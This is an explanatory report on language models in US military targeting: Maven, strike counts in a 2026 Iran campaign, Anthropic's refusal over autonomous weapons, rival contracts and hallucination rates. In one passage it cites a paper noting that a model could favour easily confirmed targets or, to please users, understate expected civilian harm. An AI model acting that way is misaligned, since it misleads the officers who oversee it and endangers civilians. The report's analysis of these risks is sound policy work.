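# Language models in lethal targeting: accuracy and human approval

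## How do language models enter the decision to strike a target?

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, deciding whether and how to attack it, and checking the result afterwards. The software that US military staffs use for this work has included language models since late 2024. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions or drafts text by predicting what comes next. Many can now read images too. The two models mentioned most in public accounts, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, are closely related to the chatbots available to the public. There is no public record of either model releasing a weapon. They are used to read and write the documents around a strike, including intelligence reports, lists of possible targets, plans and damage reports. A person still formally makes the decision, so the software is usually called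 a decision-support system.

### From sensor to damage report

Armed forces break targeting into steps. Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a warehouse.

The film is one piece of *data collection*. Satellites, radar and intercepted communications supply others, often in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main targeting-AI programme, estimated that before such software his people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public account of the American system, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

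An analyst then proposes the launcher as a target, which is called *nomination*. *Vetting* checks that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current, for example whether the object is a launcher, whether it is still there, and whether the warehouse has become a clinic since the map was last updated. *Validation* checks that a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A launcher can pass vetting and still fail validation, for instance because the strike would kill too many people nearby for what it would gain.

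Planners also have to match a weapon to the target, and software was helping them do this long before language models existed. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, the software simulates blast, heat and fragmentation to estimate the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians, and planners can lay the result over a map as a jagged shape called a "splat".

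*Approval* is the decision by an authorised person that forces may strike a particular target. For aircraft, the plan is then turned into air tasking orders, which typically extend two days ahead. After the strike, analysts carry out a *damage assessment*, studying new images and reports to judge what the weapon did. Their findings can lead to the same target being nominated again, or to the nomination of a new one. Inquirer Plus explains that the military calls the whole process, from detection to destruction, the kill chain.

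Targets that move, such as a launcher on wheels, or that nobody had chosen beforehand, are called *dynamic* targets. For these, the same steps may have to be finished in minutes rather than two days. Software that shortens the reading and planning is most useful in these cases, but an hour of double-checking is also hardest to fit in.

A *false positive* is a person, object or place that a person or program has wrongly marked as a legitimate target. The *share correct* is the proportion of nominated or approved targets that match the description in their file. Statisticians call it positive predictive value.

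### Vision, language and weapons that attack alone

News reports about "AI targeting" often run together three technologies that do different jobs.

Computer vision detects and labels objects in images or video. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, started with computer vision alone because drones were filming far more than people could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. She also describes a demonstration clip in which James Bond rides a motorbike through a market while labels such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appear around him. A vision model produces little more than a label and a position, and its typical error is a wrong label.

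A language model works mostly on what people or other programs have already recorded. It can summarise reports, rank candidate targets by some criterion, or propose courses of action. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the body that produces the military's imagery intelligence) until 2025, told Manson that language models can also absorb thousands of detections from computer vision and pick out patterns over time. Reports probably confuse the two technologies because they are used together in this way. For example, the vision model marks a truck at certain coordinates. The language model then uses a week of such marks to draft a note saying that trucks gather there every night and that the site belongs near the top of the target list. The main risk is that the note contains a hallucination, a false statement that the model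 presents as fact, such as a pattern of visits that does not appear in the detections.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack, and it need not contain a language model. Manson describes two American projects of this kind. Goalkeeper is a drone that takes off from a ship, and Whiplash turns jet skis into weapons. Engineers tried to move Maven's vision algorithms onto drones, using a large collection of data on Chinese vessels. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones. Anthropic has refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, but did allow it to support human decisions.

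Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike. That person can remain part of the procedure while contributing less to the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence, or one's own judgement, should have led one to reject it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who worries that this bias could reduce approval to "a mere formality".

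### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting and battle-management software. It is one product of Project Maven, which also includes work on automatic target recognition, and newspapers often call both "Maven". Google, an early partner, pulled out in 2018 after employees protested, but its algorithms kept supporting the project in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon eventually chose a platform built by Palantir, a data-analysis company.

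The system's main achievement is putting everything on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. When a vision model finds a possible target in live satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it. The user can select the box, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. By September, the Pentagon's AI chief was putting the number of systems replaced at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything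 app* (Croxton, 2026).

Very little of that requires a language model. Computer vision produces the boxes, and CSIS describes the part that proposes and ranks weapons for a strike only as a "recommendation algorithm". So when an official says "AI" matched a jet to a launcher, that may not have involved a language model.

The language tools are in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished company documentation reviewed by CSIS describes several of them. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use the organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff who cannot program build and test functions that run on a language model. The platform also includes a policy library, run on a language model, to help with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States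 may share with allies.

That documentation is decent evidence that the tools exist and what Palantir built them for, but it is the vendor's own description and doesn't explain how anyone uses them in a strike, so CSIS relies on demonstrations for that. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary English, gets back information and proposed courses of action, and advances parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was invented and the capabilities were still planned. A March 2026 Palantir blog post shows assistants answering questions about detections from outside software and, in another example, generating recommendations from drone data. CSIS reasonably finds the 2023 video consistent with Batir's account, but the video is only a demonstration, and none of this material shows what a targeting officer typed during the Iran war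 or what the system returned.

Some of the most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency also predates Claude's use on classified networks. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 and which many regard as the most efficient in American history. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership to bring Claude onto classified networks only in November 2024, so Claude can hardly explain the smaller staff. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates to support this.

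### The pace of strikes on Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. The White House described them all as legitimate military targets, but the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

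Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, he writes that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". The two claims may well measure different things, but Stanley defines neither, and "seconds" could refer to anything from opening a file to completing the whole targeting chain. The number of users is also uncertain. Stanley gives more than 50,000, while CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

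An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports her figures as daily capacities of around 1,000 targets before language models and 5,000 with them. No count cited here puts the strikes on Iran near 5,000 a day. By Manson's figures, Maven without a language model could have processed as many targets as American forces hit on the first day. The comparison is rough because people reject some nominated targets, but it suggests that aircraft, munitions or staff time limited the pace of the strikes more than software did.

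Counts of targets generated are even higher. The Debrief (2026) quotes an analysis by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, who wrote that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour. At that rate, one day's output would be 24 times the first day's strike list. None of these figures separates targets that planners picked before the war from dynamic ones found during it, so outsiders cannot work out how long people spent on each target.

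### Claude, Grok and the 2,000 targets

The most specific official claim about a language model in the war comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley on why the military needs Grok. The government attached the declaration to the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) when it asked a court on 15 June 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, had sued the company over air pollution from gas turbines in Mississippi that power its data centres.

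According to the government's lawyers, Stanley swore that Grok, through Maven, enabled American forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. In the declaration, as quoted by The Debrief, Stanley offers the episode as an example of how the department uses its version of Grok, but he credits the strikes to workflows in the Maven Smart System (MSS), writing that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to make them. He then calls the result a testament to the "operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". He may have meant the workflows and Grok as one thing. But a workflow can also contain vision models, weapon-matching algorithms and more than one language model, and Stanley does not say in the published passages what these workflows contained.

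The Debrief's opening says Grok fired the missiles, and the headline of *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) says the chatbot was "used to launch" them. But the functions that Fields quotes from the declaration are planning workflows, report synthesis, logistics forecasts and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", which means testing assumptions about where the enemy is and what it might do. The declaration also lists targeting among the missions Grok supports, but none of these passages describes Grok releasing a weapon.

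Stanley also had a strong reason to describe Grok's part as large, because he was explaining to a judge why xAI's data centre must keep its power. He was under oath, so he probably didn't invent Grok's role, but an oath does much less to prevent exaggeration in a phrase like "made possible by".

Other accounts describe Claude as the main model. CSIS, which does not mention the declaration, writes that Anthropic "has powered MSS's [large language model] capabilities to date", and that it was unclear which competitors' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Reporting from the first days of the war is consistent with this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted on 3 March that until recently Anthropic alone among its peers had approval for classified military systems, and that President Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase it out. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*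 (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes. L'Orient Today reported that the government had to acknowledge in March that Claude was still in use in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor", with no quick way to switch on other models in classified systems.

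The two stories can be reconciled if Grok came into use after Claude. Claude may have been used in the opening weeks and Grok, alone or alongside it, later on. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had a deal for Grok in classified systems by 3 March. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP dispatch, describes Maven as initially powered by Claude, with Grok in use by June. DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

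The pace of strikes fits that account only loosely. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is 500 a day. Manson told Bateman that, as she recalled, forces had struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days, or 600 a day, which would leave an average of about 250 a day for the rest of the 38 days. Stanley's 96 hours therefore seem more likely to have come at the start of the war, when Claude was by most accounts the model in Maven, though a later burst of strikes could also have reached that rate. If they came at the start, 500 a day was slightly below the average for that period and is little evidence of what Grok added.

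Sources also disagree about how much any language model did. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. He gives no source, and his claim doesn't separate Claude's role from that of the vision models. Manson describes a narrower role for the language models, saying they "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but speed up the processes that lead to a quick decision. The Journal's phrase "target identification" could fit either account, since it might mean spotting a launcher in a photograph or finding a known site in a pile of reports. Manson's description best fits what is known of Maven's parts. A language model would still have a good deal of influence in that role, because the ranking of a list of 1,000 candidates affects which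 ones people look at first and how long they have left for the others.

The public record does not show how many targets had any language-model output in their files, or at which step it entered. Common Dreams points out that Stanley's declaration identifies none of the 2,000 targets. The declaration also gives no dates, so Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) could not establish whether Grok was running on 28 February, when an American strike hit a school at Minab. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. Stanley's written statement to the House subcommittee two months later did not name Claude or Grok.

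## Why did Anthropic refuse to let its model select and attack targets unaided?

On 26 February 2026, two days before the strikes on Iran began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not let Claude run fully autonomous weapons because the models are not yet good enough. The next day, the Trump administration ordered the government to stop using Claude.

### The argument from reliability

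Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives fully autonomous weapons a single paragraph. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Laid out in steps, his argument is:

1. Today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.
2. In such a weapon, their errors would endanger American troops and civilians.
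3. The oversight and guardrails these weapons need do not exist yet, and without them nobody can count on the weapons to show the judgement of trained troops.
4. Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that puts troops and civilians at risk.
5. So, for now, Anthropic will not supply Claude for this use.

Amodei gives no error rate and does not say what rate would be low enough. He comes closest to a standard in his comparison with "highly trained, professional troops", which suggests that a weapon should match a soldier's judgement before anyone lets it fight alone. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reports that a person close to the company called the refusal a judgement about product safety. The source said that models behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, which in a weapon could mean "friendly fire, mission failure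 or unintended escalation". On this account, average accuracy matters less than behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A model could do well on thousands of test cases and still fail the first time an enemy hides its launchers in a way the tests did not include.

The refusal is also provisional. Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and writes that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. His argument may not hold for later models. Anthropic's most powerful model when he wrote was Claude Opus 4.6, then three weeks old, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*, and anyone relying on his judgement of that model has to judge each successor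 separately. But Amodei names no test that a model could pass, so the company alone would decide when one was reliable enough, which the Pentagon had some reason to dislike.

Many campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Amodei's objection is instead about reliability, and a weapon that never erred would answer it. He has a separate worry about concentrated power. Live Science quotes his pledge to support national defence except in ways that would make America "more like our autocratic adversaries". More reliable weapons could make that danger worse, because a government whose weapons need no soldiers does not depend on soldiers agreeing to fire. In the February statement, Amodei uses democratic values to justify refusing mass domestic surveillance, and reliability to justify refusing autonomous weapons. His sentence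 about missing oversight could support either argument, but he ties it to the judgement that troops exercise.

### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "military decision making". Biddle obtained heavily redacted copies of the contracts through a lawsuit. Amodei writes that Anthropic's contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

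Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work that August and thought Anthropic's terms too restrictive. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises a podcast in which he gave his side. He said he put scenarios to the company for three months, and Anthropic would offer an exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile, then another for a drone swarm. Michael concluded that exceptions would never be enough, because he couldn't predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then began to insist that its AI suppliers allow "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

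A raid in January made relations worse. American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude, and an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir whether the model had been used. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon says the executive was raising concerns about the operation, which Anthropic denies.

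Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on the 27th to drop its restrictions, or it would cancel the contract and label the company a supply-chain risk. That designation, meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries, would also shut Anthropic out of other contractors' military work. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic hand over the technology. Amodei pointed out that officials were treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in the other.

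The Pentagon sent new wording the night before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a clause from the talks in which the Pentagon would promise "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate for a particular weapon. Zvi thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons by the end, and that the remaining obstacle was the analysis of bulk data on Americans. If he is right, the reliability argument did not end the talks. But he relies partly on private sources and openly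 sides with Anthropic, so his account is only plausible.

The deadline passed without a deal. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the formal designation followed in early March. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials had urged the court to reconsider its decision.

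Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He did not compare the models' accuracy.

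### The Pentagon's replies

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and was only asking to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Michael's later remarks better explain why the Pentagon would fight Anthropic's ban on something it said it didn't want. On the podcast in March, he said he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". It also notes a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. When asked whether there would always be a human in the loop, Hegseth replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", as quoted in Gizmodo's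 *The Rest of Big Tech Piles In to Take the Pentagon Deal*. Parnell may have accurately described the plans for Claude in February, but his denial was a much weaker guide to what the Pentagon would want in a few years.

The larger disagreement was over who decides how the government uses the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said Michael held that the government should have the final say. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier, before or after the fact. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI,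 is troubled that companies make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations".

Amodei concedes that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he claims Anthropic's right to decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. That right doesn't depend on whether the use is lawful, just as an aircraft's maker can say it isn't ready for a flight that would be legal. The government can also buy from someone else, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the answer to such a disagreement was simply "to cancel the contract". Amodei has the stronger argument, although it was weaker in February than it would be now, because Claude was then the only model running on the military's classified systems and Anthropic's refusal limited what the military could do until a replacement arrived. Michael himself later called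 that dependence on one model a mistake by the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's main example was an incoming missile. At a meeting in January, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. On the podcast, Michael described a scenario in which Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous shot would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. He also gave the example of a laser that shoots down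 drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

These are good arguments against a ban with no exceptions, because a mistaken shot in space endangers few bystanders, while waiting for a person could lead to the loss of a city. They do not carry over easily to the targeting work in Iran. A central question there is whether a truck beside a warehouse is a civilian vehicle, which nobody has to work out for a warhead in space. Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like the warhead, so these cases are weak evidence that its remaining restriction was unreasonable. It is also unclear what a language model would contribute during those 90 seconds.

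### Is full autonomy the right place to stop?

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues for a much wider restriction in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She thinks nobody should use generative AI, which includes language models, to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until researchers can model and predict hallucinations.

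Cummings argues that tasks become harder to automate as they involve more uncertainty. Existing automation does well at tasks that require skill, such as keeping a drone level, and at tasks that require following rules, such as keeping it inside a permitted area. Automation is harder when no rule fits and the system has to form its own plan, and hardest when important facts are unknown and someone has to use judgement. She gives the example of a plant in Iraq that the United States bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had put up a sign in English saying that the plant made baby milk. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. To decide well, an officer would have had to consider what the plant had made in the past, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Cummings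 says that language models can imitate such reasoning but cannot do it reliably, and that their hallucinations add uncertainty to decisions that already involve the most.

Many of her figures come from tests of GPT-4, such as a success rate of about 12 percent at planning without significant human help, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Her point about prediction holds up better. Amodei asks for reliability, while she wants to know in advance when a system will fail. Crews can work safely with a sensor that fails in fog because they know not to trust it then. A model that erred much less often, but with no pattern to its errors, might be reliable enough for Amodei and still too unpredictable for her.

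Anthropic can reply that its terms keep a person in place to catch the errors. Amodei also endorses partly autonomous weapons without proposing that a language model should run them. Cummings accepts part of this. In an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, she said people could use the models for strike planning, "but you need to verify, verify, verify". In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), published by GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, she recommends strict testing and governance for AI-enabled weapons in general and opposes outright bans, but calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for them. So she objects to generative AI in particular, and would not use full autonomy as the test for which weapons are acceptable.

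She also told the AP that Amodei "caused this mess" because Anthropic had spent years promoting ridiculous hype about what the models could do. She puts half the blame on the company and half on the Pentagon, for firing the people who would have advised against such uses. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but Amodei's warning could still be correct.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised a different objection, aimed at the blacklisting of Anthropic. Michael had suggested on CNBC that Claude might "pollute" the military's supply chain, partly because such models hallucinate. Marcus agreed that hallucinating models are dangerous in war machines, but said the problem was not specific to Anthropic: "Either all the LLMs are supply chain risks ..." His point also complicates Anthropic's position, because if every supplier's model has this flaw,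 one company's refusal merely sends the Pentagon to another unreliable model.

This doesn't undermine Amodei's argument, which is only about what Anthropic will supply. But whether the refusal protects civilians depends on what competitors do. It had some influence on them. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he would push for the same limits. After signing his own deal, Altman wrote that there were "many things the technology just isn't ready for". He was speaking generally, but he had commercial reasons to say the opposite, so the remark gives some support to Amodei's claim about reliability.

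Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help draw up a list of targets as long as a person made the decision. The hardest objection to answer is that if models behave unpredictably in new situations, they will also do so when ranking targets. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Live Science that software which produces long target lists for human approval has "automated, essentially, the targeting element", even if it falls outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon.

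American policy has the same gap, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons but not software that recommends targets. The paper describes several ways such software could go wrong with a person still formally in control. An enemy could feed it false sensor data. A model whose training rewarded easily confirmed results might favour easy targets over important ones. A model that tends to please its users might understate the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, and the paper claims only that they could plausibly occur in military use. Even without such failures, it argues, these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An officer who receives ten ranked options may never learn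 what the eleventh was. Khlaaf goes further and argues that attention to companies' red lines draws scrutiny away from the inaccuracy of generative AI in any military role.

The defence of Anthropic's position is that a wrong recommendation kills nobody unless a person accepts it. If a model makes 100 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch 90, 10 get through, whereas a fully autonomous weapon has no reviewer to catch any. The distinction between recommending targets and attacking them unaided therefore matters to the extent that reviewers find mistakes, and it disappears if they approve everything. Asaro accepts that people who choose the final list provide the kind of supervision his group wants, but he treats how much they check as a separate question. Amodei's argument therefore depends on human review catching enough errors to make the use acceptable, and he offers no evidence for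 this in his statement. If review doesn't catch enough, his promise not to supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk" would seem to rule out some decision support too.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

All three competitors accepted some version of "all lawful" use. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which The Next Web notes had by then merged with xAI. The agreements differ in what they add to that permission.

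OpenAI reached its deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company describes its red line there as no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract has a narrower restriction. It bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where none of those requires it. The standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

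OpenAI says the contract ties the military to law and policy as they stood at signing, even if the government later changes them. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) compared the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contracts, and concluded that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The text seems to support their conclusion, because it gives a date for Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers to law and policy with no date. The dispute could soon matter in practice, since Michael is calling for a new policy on autonomy.

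OpenAI relies more on engineering. The military can use its models only through the cloud, never on computers aboard a weapon, and the company keeps control of its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board. That is probably true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a distant data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. Zvi reports that Anthropic considered the cloud restriction irrelevant because such models would always run in the cloud.

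There is also a dispute over how often OpenAI's military models should refuse a request. The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. Outsiders cannot check their account because the government has blacked out the matching passage in the later contract, along with a whole section on "System Oversight".

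Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* quotes the contract, under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic's restriction leaves target selection open, but it is unclear whether Google's clause covers a target list for piloted aircraft or only selection by an autonomous weapon. "Should not" also reads as advice, and the contract does not define "appropriate". Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, and has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to 9to5Google. Critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) say that the language behind Google's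 and OpenAI's promises is not legally binding.

In February, Google did withdraw from one weapons project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Less is known about xAI than about the other companies. It had agreed to "all lawful purposes" use, including for classified work, before Anthropic's deadline. Neither the xAI papers nor the Google papers released to Biddle contain a section on oversight, but he was still waiting for both companies' agreements covering classified networks.

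| Company | Permitted use | Terms on autonomous weapons | Safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 contract | Narrower than "all lawful use" | Not among the permitted uses, according to Amodei | Anthropic built in its own safeguards |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Google must help to adjust them on request |
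| xAI | "All lawful purposes" | No oversight section in the papers Biddle obtained | Undisclosed |

To enforce any of these terms, a company needs to see something of what the military does with its model. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Google cannot see the queries or the answers on classified networks that are cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web. Anthropic seems to have had a limited view as well. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

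## What mistakes do language models make on targeting and intelligence tasks?

Amodei's argument from reliability did not include error rates. Researchers can explain fairly well where a language model's errors come from, but they are much less certain how often those errors occur in military work. The public evidence is mainly four tests on publicly available models and two incidents that insiders described to reporters.

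### Where the errors come from

Some facts can't be predicted from patterns in text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays. A model can learn grammar from many sentences, but no rule connects a person's name to a date, so the model has to have seen the date, preferably often. The paper, written mostly at OpenAI, argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The contents of one warehouse in southern Iran are the same kind of fact, and if they changed last week, no training text mentions the new contents.

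The model could answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing is better than declining only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. A targeting assistant would need a rule of this kind, probably with a much higher penalty.

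OpenAI's figures from 2025 suggest that comparing only right answers can favor the worse model for intelligence work. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and the later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75 percent of the time, while the newer model declined about half the questions and was wrong on 26 percent.

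Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measures the same habit by counting how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. In November 2025 the rate was 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although that model also got the most questions right, at 53 percent. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, was a little over a quarter. These questions test memory, whereas Maven's language tools mostly work on documents they are given. In the easier task of summarizing a supplied document, the software company Vectara found that same month that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other leading models added unsupported claims to more than 10 percent of their summaries. All these models now have successors, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

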